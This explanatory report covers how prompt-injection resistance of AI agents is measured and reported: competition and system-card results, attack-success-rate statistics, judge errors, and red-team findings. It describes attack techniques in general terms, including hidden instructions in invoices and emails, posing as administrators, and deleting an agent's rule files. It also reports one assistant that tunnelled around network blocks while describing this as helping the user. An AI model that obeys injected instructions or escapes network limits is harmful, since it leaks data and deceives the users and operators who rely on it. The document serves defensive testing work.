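Dziemian and colleagues also found that a model's capability predicted little about how well it resisted attacks. They compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Models with higher scores were slightly harder to attack (a correlation of −0.31), but with so few models, that could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against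 Kimi. Within the Claude family, the more capable models did resist better. The researchers conclude that the developer's training methods matter more than general ability. In the 2024 AgentDojo tests, by contrast, more capable models tended to be easier to attack.

The competition tested models without the filters that providers put around them, and the organisers asked vendors to turn off any that were on by default. Most models also ran with extended reasoning off, and attackers could not build up an attack over several turns. The rates are therefore useful for comparing models, as CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends, but they are not the rates an attacker would get against a finished product.

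Gray Swan planned to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and current models. At least one later round took place, in April 2026, judging by OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes a benchmark built from attacks collected in the first two quarters of that year.

### What the newest system cards report

Model providers describe a new model's tests and safeguards in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or beat Claude Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, which the prompt-injection scores alone would not reveal. When users themselves made malicious requests in coding and computer-use tests, without the safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, Opus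 5.5 refused less often than any other model in the comparison.

The Opus 5 results from July were already low. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes them from Anthropic's card for the model. On Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The rates for Opus 4.8, an earlier model, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on a browser agent across 129 test scenarios. Neither article gives the safeguard setting used for its figures, and that setting can change a result completely.

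OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September, had an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts on a benchmark of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks covering coding, tool use and computer use. OpenAI tested it with safeguards enabled, so the figure reflects both the model and its safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 27.0% in the same comparison but 20.0% in Anthropic's card, so the attacks or settings must have differed. Comparing Opus 5's 2.0% with Astra's 8.5% therefore does not establish that Astra is four times as easy to attack.

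OpenAI also runs its own tests with GPT-Red, a model trained to write attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. For Astra, the indirect rate fell to 0.21% per attempt. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and continued the method for Astra, so both models may be less resistant to other attackers than to GPT-Red.

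Published results from GPT-Red and the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card differ. Between Sol and Astra, GPT-Red's success rate fell to about an eighteenth, while the Gray Swan rate fell to about a third (although one counts single attempts and the other counts 15). The two tests also rank OpenAI's models differently. Sol, the most capable of the GPT-5.6 models, was the most robust of them on the Gray Swan benchmark but the least robust against GPT-Red, which had lower success rates against the other two, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%).

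The Hacker News (2026) reports that an early version of GPT-Red used false reasoning text in direct attacks, which succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and now succeed less than 10% of the time against Sol. The article calls this type of attack new, but participants in the 2025 challenge had already used false reasoning text. GPT-Red also attacked a command-line coding agent in ten tasks that OpenAI had kept out of its training. It extracted sensitive data in more of these tasks than GPT-5.5 did when OpenAI prompted that model to act as the attacker.

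Gray Swan has since published its own comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Google, which had the weakest model in the Arena, had the strongest in this test. Models whose parameters anyone can download generally did worse than closed ones. An application maker's choice of model therefore still makes a very large difference.

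### Surface, attempts and safeguards

The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on where it works. VentureBeat compared two settings from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, 200 attack attempts all failed, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% after 200 attempts.

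Anthropic's figures for three models show how much its safeguards contribute:

| Model and surface | Counted over | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Chrome browser extension | each attempt | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, browser agent | each attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |

For the Chrome extension, Anthropic used an automated attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work. An older set of safeguards had reduced the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, so readers learn little from knowing that safeguards are on unless they also know which ones. Opus 4.8 has worse results than Opus 4.5 in the table, probably because the attacks had become stronger. VentureBeat notes that in the Opus 4.8 card the rate fell with each generation, from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6. With safeguards on and extended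 reasoning off, no attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in any of the 129 test environments.

The column with safeguards on describes Anthropic's own product. A company that builds its own browser agent on the model may not get the same filters, and its results would then likely be closer to those in the column without safeguards.

Attack success rates also depend on which attacks are used. Opus 4.5's rate in the Arena was 0.5% per attempt, averaged over all the attacks participants tried, weak or strong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives its rates on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred.

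Companies also differ in what they disclose. OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 reported a test that covered only the connectors linking the model to other services and used attacks OpenAI already knew. The Astra card drops that test because recent models nearly always pass it, and adds the Gray Swan results.

### What testers found in finished products

Products can fail in ways that have little to do with a model's attack success rate. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* summarizes six months of tests by the company's red team on agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run around the clock. Employees could reach most of them through a chat program. Four faults kept recurring: the wrong people could use the agent, and the agent could run any code, connect to any outside address, and read passwords and keys.

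An article on Mondaq, a legal and business publishing site, describes a test of a consumer assistant sold for everyday personal, business or household tasks. The testers used only the chat window that every customer has, and gained root access, meaning full control, to the computing environment where the assistant ran.

Neither account says how many products were tested or how many attacks failed, so both are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. The article does not name the assistant, so outsiders cannot check the story, and its authors sell this kind of testing.

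The most common fault in NVIDIA's tests was a failure to restrict who could use the agent. Some agents held one employee's credentials but answered anyone on the company's internal network. If the email assistant had this fault, a kitchen trainee could get the owner's mail by asking for it. This takes no prompt injection, and a more robust model would not prevent it, because the request looks like normal use. NVIDIA's testers found it much harder to attack agents that ignored unauthorised users.

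The consumer assistant had a related problem, since it could do far more than its purpose required. It could run vulnerability scanners and open its environment to the public internet, which a household assistant rarely needs to do. According to the paper, such agents often run under a cloud account with too many rights, so an attacker with a small foothold can take over the whole machine.

Many agents have a command line because it saves the developer from building a separate tool for each task. Anyone who can influence what the model writes may be able to run programs on the agent's machine. Some developers add a second model to review the commands. NVIDIA found this a weak defence because the dangerous commands are often ordinary ones, such as installing a software package or running a project's tests. If the attacker supplied the package, installing it runs the attacker's code. Removing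 the command line is not always enough, because an agent that can write files may still be able to change a settings file that another program later executes.

Limits on outgoing connections slowed NVIDIA's testers and made their attacks less reliable. Without a direct connection to the machine, they had to do everything through the conversation, get past output filters and start again whenever the agent began to refuse. The consumer assistant had no effective limit of this kind. When one outgoing route was blocked, the assistant tried several tunnelling services, which carry traffic around such blocks, until one worked, and it described each step as helping the user.

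The model contributed to this failure by persistently pursuing the attacker's goal. But the developers had configured the agent to be resourceful and to act without asking, and the network allowed the connection. The attack would have been harder if the model had refused the first request, but blocking outgoing traffic would have stopped it whatever the model did.

NVIDIA's testers found access tokens in code repositories, command histories and the settings of the running program, all of which an agent with a command line can read. In some cases the network limits held, but the testers still got the credentials by leading the agent step by step into printing them in the chat. In the consumer product, the testers collected internal credentials, service tokens and private keys. Training a model not to reveal secrets reduces this risk, but a secret that the agent cannot reach is safe even if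 the model fails. NVIDIA recommends temporary credentials that cover one task and expire when it ends.

The most common defence NVIDIA's team met was a written instruction telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model as a check. The testers got past these defences by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the system, by moving towards the goal in small steps, or by hiding the harmful part in routine work. One agent wrote and ran a program that gave the testers remote control of its machine. This weakness is in the model, and it is the one the competitions measure.

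In the consumer assistant, a permissions fault made the model's weakness worse. The assistant's safety rules were stored in ordinary text files that the agent's account could edit. After the testers deleted the rules, the agent complied even more readily. It scanned its environment and wrote a plan for attacking it, which the testers did not carry out.

The testers also had the agent write an email with hidden instructions for any other agent that read it, much as Greshake and colleagues had done with their test application. The testers present this as a proof of concept and do not describe taking over a real customer's agent. Whether such an email works depends largely on the model that reads it, and the application's permissions determine how far it can spread.

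## What does an attack success rate tell us?

An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by a chosen total, and the rate depends heavily on that choice. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues counted 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. But participants submitted only 67,634 of those attempts for judging, after seeing how the agent responded, and 12.8% of these succeeded. The higher figure partly reflects how well participants could recognise a promising response. The published rates use all attempts, so unsubmitted attempts count as failures even though no judge looked at them.

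Testers can also report the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 60 times, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%). A company can use the 35% to judge whether a determined attacker can get in at all, but it needs the rate per attempt to estimate how many malicious emails will work.

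Suppose the maker of the email assistant tries 15 malicious emails 20 times each, and four of the emails succeed at least once, for a total of nine successes in 300 tries. The success rate is 3% by try and 27% by email. The maker should report both rates, along with the counts.

### From one attempt to many

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and assume the attempts are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

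If each try independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.995^100, or about 61%, so the attacker has about a 39% chance of getting in at least once. The attacker's chance passes 50% at 139 tries.

| Success rate per try | Within 10 tries | Within 100 tries | Within 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
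| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Two attack success rates are comparable only if both attacks had the same number of tries at each request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison that didn't meet this condition. It reported that a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one, GCG, on 31%. But Generation Exploitation collected 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising, while GCG collected one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

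Chouldechova and colleagues then gave Llama 2 7B, an old Meta model, 160 requests 50 times each, without a jailbreak and using a setting that makes responses more random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. Much of the jailbreaks' apparent effect may have come from repeated attempts.

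### The CAISI hijacking tests

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested agents built on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The model was among the most resistant to attacks in AgentDojo, the simulated office. CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in the benchmark and adding more dangerous goals for the attacker: running a malicious program, stealing files in bulk, and sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet. They frequently got the agent to do each of these.

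The red team then wrote new attacks for this particular model. It developed them on a random subset of the user tasks in the workspace environment and tested them on other tasks, because an attack might work only on the tasks it was developed on. The strongest of the benchmark's own attacks succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the Slack, travel and banking environments, so a real attacker may not need to know much about the environment in advance.

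Both figures describe the same model. The 11% was a fair measurement of the old attacks, but anyone who took it as a property of the model would have been wrong by a factor of seven. Although a buyer can't learn much about today's models from rates this old, the size of the gap is a reason to ask who wrote the attacks behind any low figure, and which model they wrote them for.

CAISI also looked at five of the attacker's goals separately. The average success rate across them was 57%, but the rates varied widely. The average also gives each goal equal weight, although some, such as sending a stranger a harmless email, would do far less damage than others. Running a malicious script had a high success rate and could enable many further attacks. Stealing and deleting the user's files, then demanding a ransom, had a low rate, but CAISI argues that a company should still take it seriously because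 the damage would be so great.

An average attack success rate can improve while the product gets worse. Suppose a new filter in the email assistant cuts the success rate for harmless emails from 90% to 10%, while the rate for payroll leaks rises from 5% to 15%. The average of the two falls from 47.5% to 12.5%, but the catering firm is worse off because more of the harmful attacks succeed.

Some test sets include harmless requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier jailbreak study had treated as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that clearly broke no rule. The earlier study's success rate of over 80% in that category is therefore weak evidence that the models were dangerous.

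### Why 25 tries did not reach 100%

CAISI then made each attack 25 times, and the average success rate over the five goals rose from 57% to 80%. The formula predicts almost 100%, because with p = 57% the chance of 25 failures in a row is less than one in a billion.

Putting an average success rate into the formula gives too high an answer whenever tasks differ in difficulty, as they do here. Suppose an attack on one agent works 20% of the time on every task, while an attack on another always works on a fifth of the tasks and never on the rest. Both agents have an average rate of 20% on the first try. After 25 tries, the rate is 99.6% for the first agent and still 20% for the second, because extra tries add nothing on tasks where the attack has already worked or never will. Real agents fall somewhere between these two.

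The Decoder's reported rates for Opus 4.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark of strong attacks show the same pattern. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, but the reported rates were 33.6% and 63%.

The 39% calculated above for a rate of 0.5% needs the same correction if the 0.5% is Opus 4.5's average in the Arena. Suppose that the 24 scenarios nobody broke are unbreakable, that the other 13 are equally easy, and that participants spread their attempts evenly. The success rate in those 13 scenarios is 1.4% per try, which gives an attacker a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. The chance in the other 24 is zero, so the average across all 37 is 27%. A company whose product resembles one of the 13 should plan for the 76% chance.

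Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts, because somebody whose first invoice fails will usually change the next one. CAISI's 25 repetitions of the same attack don't capture that. It is safer to test with as many tries as the attacker could plausibly make, and to let the testers revise their attacks, than to extrapolate from one try.

### When no attack succeeds

Suppose that none of the maker's 300 tries succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. To find out how high it could reasonably be, we can look for the rate that would produce n failures in a row only 5% of the time:

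(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. For 0 successes in 300 tries, the bound is 1%.

If an attack fails in all of 300 independent tries, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. An attacker with a 1% chance per try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. To lower the upper limit on the success rate to 0.1%, the application's maker would need about 3,000 tries without a success. An email that fails 20 times in a row could still work about 14% of the time.

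The rule also assumes that the 300 tries are independent. The maker has 15 emails, and if each one nearly always gets the same result, 300 tries provide little more information than 15, for which the bound is about 18%. Emails that the assistant never opened should not count. If it opened only 120 of the 300, the bound rises to 2.5%, even if those 120 tries were independent. The rule doesn't account for bad test design either. It would give a bound of 0.6% for the 500 invoices that testers pasted into a chat window with no mailbox attached, even though that system had no payroll file to leak.

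Above all, the bound applies only to attacks drawn from the same distribution as the ones in the test. An adversary searches for an attack that works rather than drawing one at random. If AgentDojo's own attacks had failed against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in all 300 attempts, the bound would have been 1%, but it would not have applied to an attack that CAISI's red team wrote the following week. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) notes that adaptive attackers have broken many defences whose developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

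Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers say exactly which probability they are estimating by specifying the attacker's possible goals, knowledge and resources, and what counts as success. Readers can then at least see which attackers the 1% applies to.

### Errors by the judge

These calculations assume that the judge is right. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it counts as successes. The measured rate is then, on average, t × a + f × (1 − a).

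Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In their example, half of the attacks on each system succeed, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, the judge recognises 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, and the measured rate is 60%. They also cite a real example, a jailbreak study in which the judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

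False alarms matter most when the true rate is low. If 0.5% of attacks succeed, and the judge detects 90% of successes but wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes, the measured rate is 1.4%, and about two thirds of the reported successes are false alarms. Missed successes matter most when the count is zero. If the judge misses half of all successes, 0 in 300 is compatible with a true rate of 2%, double the bound given by the rule of three.

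The maker can estimate t and f by having people label a sample of the results, then solve the formula for a. It has to do this separately for each model or version it compares, because the error rates may differ. If the measured rate is close to f, correcting it won't help much, and somebody has to read every reported success.

### Uneven effort

In an open competition, the rate also depends on which models and scenarios people choose to attack. Participants in the Arena made about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 on Opus 4.5. Dividing by the number of attempts adjusts for this difference, but not for who made the attempts or which scenarios they picked.

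The models were not all tested on the same scenarios either. Three of them could not read images, so they were not tested on computer use. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in that category, and without it the gap between Gemini and the next most vulnerable model would have been much smaller. GPT-5.1 was tested only on the last wave of scenarios.

Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for tool use. Roughly 90,000 independent attempts would produce an interval that narrow. But a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and many attempts were variations on earlier ones, so the real uncertainty must be greater. The organisers also ran each attack only once.

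The ranking of the models is more reliable than their attack success rates. Most models had 130 to 160 attackers, the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate, and the ranking stayed largely stable throughout the competition. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in real use.

### Many attacks, few techniques

Some of the Arena's 8,648 successes exploit the same weakness. Dziemian and colleagues identified five templates that worked across several scenarios and models with only small changes, and four of the five each came from a single participant. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, raises the same doubt about companies that advertise tests against thousands of successful attacks, many of which may be the same attack.

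Repetition matters because developers train models on the attacks that red teams collect. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection makes a model more robust. It used two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which learn by trial and error to write injections. Both attacked the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 combinations of a user task and an attacker's goal. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the combinations and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

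The researchers then trained a copy of the model on each collection and attacked the copies with three methods not used in the training. Two of these methods allowed up to about 250 tries at each task. For each copy, the researchers took the highest of the three success rates, which was 47.5% for the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% for the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

These percentages represent 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40. He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained Qwen3-4B, which makes the test harder than a random sample. They repeated the comparison with Llama-8B, another small model, and with a second training method, in which the model copies what it did on the same task when there was no attack. They also included their own attacker, PIPETTE-Red. The table gives the number of hijacked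 tasks out of 40 after training on each collection.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trial and error | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, trial and error | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, copying | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection gave the worse result in three of the four rows, but in two of those the difference is only one or two tasks. On Llama-8B, PISmith had collected only 7% more attacks than RL-Hammer, so that comparison barely tests the effect of a larger collection. The case against large collections rests mostly on the third row, where the results were 19 and 11. A rough test that treats these as separate samples puts the gap just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

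He and colleagues suspect that the attackers kept reusing a few tricks. Once an attacker learns a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns its reward by repeating it everywhere. Both tools have a mechanism to encourage variety, but it measures differences in wording, and RL-Hammer's developers had found that their tool could satisfy it by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

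To check this explanation, the researchers used a language model to describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, and reduced the descriptions to a short list of strategies. Another model then graded, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks from a separate source. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's list levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early. PIPETTE-Red, which earns an extra reward for successful attacks that its list can't yet explain, reached about 0.60. Nobody has compared the grading model's scores with human judgements, and He and colleagues do not claim to have shown that narrow coverage is the only cause of the gap.

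PIPETTE-Red also collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, and training on them gave the best result in every row. So a large collection does no harm in itself, but the number of attacks isn't a good guide to how much a model can learn from them.

Some of the low attack success rates in the table came with a drop in performance on ordinary tasks. Before training, Llama-8B completed 40% of these tasks with no attack present. After it learned by copying from RL-Hammer's collection, it completed 15%. An agent that completes few tasks is hard to hijack, so reports of attack success rates also need to include how well the agent still does ordinary tasks.

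### Measuring coverage

Damianakis and Psounis propose reporting technique coverage alongside the attack success rate. Technique coverage is the share of techniques on a published list that produced at least one successful injection. The list comes from *SoK* (2026), which sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text. The version they used has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 finer variants.

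A red-teaming system can have a higher success rate yet find fewer distinct vulnerabilities. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from ASPIRE, another automated red-teaming system. When it only refined attacks that already worked, it succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. When it only explored new attacks, it succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81. A developer who wants to repair the product would prefer the second result.

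They also cite tests of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in which an attacker free to use any technique failed in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. An attacker limited to one technique, which fakes part of the conversation's structure, failed in only 36%. The unrestricted attacker could have used that technique too, so it evidently had not exhausted its options. A low success rate for a general attacker can therefore hide a serious weakness to one kind of attack.

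Coverage figures are also ambiguous. A technique may be missing from the successes because the model resisted it or because nobody tried it. A team that tries all 34 techniques and succeeds with two gets the same coverage, 6%, as a team that tries only those two. *SoK* suggests counting the classes of attack that a team has tried, which would distinguish the two cases, but does not test the idea. The maker of the email assistant can record which techniques its testers tried, how many attempts they made with each, and which worked, but the list will still contain only techniques that somebody has already thought of.

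## How are findings recorded and reported?

In the example above, four of the maker's 15 malicious emails succeeded at least once, with nine successes in 300 tries. The developers have to fix whatever let those four through, and someone outside the company may later want to check the fix. Both need a record that would let another team repeat the attack under the same conditions.

A model's answers vary and its environment changes, so Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan) advises testers to set clear success criteria, choose a number of attempts to match, and record the conditions and result of each run.

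### What another team needs to know

To know what the testers attacked, another team needs not only the product's name but also the versions of the application, the model and the developer's instructions, as well as the tools, permissions and active defences. *AgentCanary* (2026), which presents a framework for testing agents, found that the software surrounding a model could shift the model's security score by 15.2 points.

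Versions also matter when interpreting a result later. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes rounds in which the defender moved first, but only five had a detailed review of whether the patch was in place. The researchers therefore can't assume that the attacker overcame the patch in every round it won.

The record also needs to state what the attacker knew and where the injection was placed, and to include a full transcript. A company's normal logs are a poor substitute for the transcript. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) points out that when an agent borrows a user's login, the logs make it appear that the user did everything. The catering firm's mail log would show that the employee sent the payroll file, and only the transcript would show that the assistant had just read a malicious invoice.

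When a model judges whether an attack succeeded, *What Counts as Attack Success?* recommends reporting the model's instructions, its version and the score that counts as a success. If people checked the model's verdicts, the record should list which attempts they read and what they decided. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* lacked this information for its own spot checks, so nobody can calculate how accurate its labels were.

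Failed attacks need an explanation too. In *AgentCanary*'s tests of indirect injection, agents typically scored above 90 for safe outcomes but below 50 for recognising the attack. An agent that avoids harm without noticing the attack may have been lucky, and a slightly different email might succeed against it.

Some tools fill in part of the record automatically. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that turns each attack into a finding with six fields: severity, a score for how fully the target complied, the best attack text and the response to it, the attack method, the matching categories in public risk lists, and a link to the whole conversation. The list doesn't include the number of tries, the cause, the fix or the retest, so somebody would have to add them.

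### One record for the email assistant

This record is invented and contains no attack text. It covers the most successful of the four emails.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | EA-03, 7 September 2026 |
| Application | Email assistant 4.2.1, closed copy with two invented firms |
| Model | Rented, provider's version of 3 August 2026, default settings |
| Developer's instructions | Version 31, stored with the log |
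| Tools and permissions | Search mail, read attachments, send mail; access to everything the test employee can open, including payroll |
| Active defences | Incoming-mail filter 2.4; approval of outgoing mail off; provider's own filters unknown |
| Attacker's knowledge | Has practised on a paid subscription; cannot see the firm's mailbox or the assistant's replies |
| Place of injection | Text inside an invoice attached to one email |
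| User's request | Forward the latest invoice to accounts |
| Attacker's goal | Send the March payroll file to an address outside the firm |
| Attack text and transcripts | Restricted file, two named custodians |
| Tries and successes | 20 tries, 4 successes |
| Failed tries | 2 emails unread; 5 warnings to the employee; 9 with no sign that the assistant noticed |
| Judge's verdict | Program that searches the outbox for the payroll file: 4 successes |
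| Human check | One tester read all 20 transcripts and agreed each time |
| Severity | High: severe impact, high likelihood |
| Cause | The model followed an instruction in the invoice; the sending tool accepted an address the employee had not named |
| First fix and retest | New filter rule. Same email: 0 successes in 20. New emails written against the rule: 5 in 100 |
| Second fix and retest | Sending tool holds attachments to new outside addresses for approval. Direct calls to the tool: all 50 held. New emails: 0 successes in 100 |
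| Status | Closed for the sending tool; leaks through links and images in the reply still untested |

The entry for the provider's filters is "unknown" because the application's maker rents the model and can't see them. If the provider changes those filters, another team could follow the record exactly and still get a different result.

### Rating severity when an attack works only sometimes

A flaw in ordinary software usually works every time under the same conditions, so its severity depends mainly on the damage it can do and how hard it is to exploit. The malicious invoice, by contrast, worked in four of 20 tries. The platform in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* bases severity on the attacker's goal and how fully the target complied. Neither reflects how often the attack works, so an attack that succeeds completely once in 1,000 tries could get the same rating as one that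 succeeds half the time.

In its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) suggests rating severity and likelihood separately and lists factors for each. Severity rises if the application works in a high-stakes field, affects vulnerable people or connects to other systems. Likelihood rises if the application acts without human oversight, produces more output than people can review or accepts open-ended input.

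These factors describe the application in general, but for a particular finding the maker can also use the measured success rate and the number of tries a real attacker could make. At the measured rate of 20% per email, an attacker who sends ten emails has an 89% chance of at least one success, assuming the tries are independent. Four successes in 20 tries is a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 44%. But the likelihood is high even at 6%, because ten emails would still give the attacker a 46% chance.

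Some harms are bad enough that how often they occur should not affect the decision to release. IMDA calls the limits on such harms "hard-gates" and recommends a threshold of zero in benchmark tests for output such as illegal content. It also advises companies to set thresholds before testing, so they can't change the limits after seeing the results. If the maker had decided in advance that no email may leak the payroll file, one success in 300 would have been enough to hold back the release.

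Recording likelihood and impact as separate ratings helps because they change for different reasons. A new attack can quickly raise the likelihood, but the impact stays the same until someone changes what the assistant can access.

### Why an old attack that now fails proves little

After the first fix, the old email failed 20 times in a row. If it still worked 20% of the time, 20 straight failures would occur in only about 1 in 100 such retests. But if it had worked only 6% of the time all along, they would occur in 29% of retests without any fix. The maker needed more tries even to show that it had stopped this one email.

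The larger problem is that the new filter rule may recognise only the old wording. In the invented record, the testers wrote new emails with the rule in mind, and 5% of attempts succeeded. New attacks also succeeded more often than old ones in CAISI's hijacking tests. *AgentCanary* found that letting attacks evolve during a test lowered security scores for direct prompt injection attacks by up to about 26 points. Disguising malicious skills (instruction files that users install) lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 84.4 to 31.6.

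The second fix is easier to check because ordinary program code holds the message, however the model reads an invoice. The testers could call the sending tool directly and see whether it held every attachment to a new address. That test would give much stronger evidence than 50 failed emails. But an employee could still approve a malicious message without reading it, and an image in the reply could still carry data out.

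A passed retest also goes out of date. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) warns that updates to the model, the tools or the code can make an assessment obsolete soon after it is finished. IMDA advises companies to repeat their tests after a significant change, such as a new model, new instructions from the developer or a new integration. It recommends running the same benchmarks again, which can reveal that an old fault has returned but is unlikely to reveal a new kind of attack. To find new kinds of attack, the maker also has to give its testers time to write new attacks against the changed version.

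### From the testers' log to the regulator

The finding about the payroll file goes into four documents, each for a different reader. The **team's log**, the fullest of the four, contains the attack text, all 300 transcripts and every verdict, including the failures. It still lacks some information, such as attacks that the testers thought of but never tried, and anything that happened on the model provider's servers.

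The **report to the client** goes to whoever ordered the test or relies on it, in this case the catering firm. It describes the attack in general terms and gives the affected version, the four successes in 20 tries, the severity and the fixes. It should also list what the firm needs to do, such as keeping approval of outgoing mail switched on. The firm doesn't get the transcripts, so it can't check whether the judge was right or whether the other 11 emails were serious attempts. A client that runs its own copy of the assistant would also need the attack text, because it has to do its own retesting.

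Readers of the **public summary** might learn only that the maker's red team found one serious fault and the developers fixed it. The summary would then omit the number of attempts, the success rate, the conditions and the failure of the first fix.

A single grade leaves out even more detail. *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, by the AI Verify Foundation, explains how to use the foundation's open-source tool for IMDA's tests. Users choose the number of prompts, and the tool produces an overall grade from A to E. They can then download a report or a more detailed data file. Two applications with an A may have been tested with very different numbers of prompts, so a buyer should ask for the data file too.

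A short summary is more useful when a full report follows. IMDA (2026) published its first observations from a red-teaming challenge on data leaks and promised to publish detailed findings later in the year. One observation was that in some languages the AI did not recognise that different phrases for secret information meant the same thing, which could make its protections easier to get around. Developers can learn what to look for from this observation, which does not describe a complete attack.

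The **regulator's copy** must contain at least what the law requires, and it can include confidential details that the public summary leaves out. The main danger is that somebody combines the findings into a total. "Nine successes in 300 tries, all fixed" would be true of the email assistant, but it would hide that one email succeeded 20% of the time and that its first fix was inadequate. The regulator may not be able to repeat the test, because by then the maker has updated the application and the provider may have withdrawn the model. The maker should therefore keep the log available and prepare this copy from it rather than from the public summary, which lacks some of the details.

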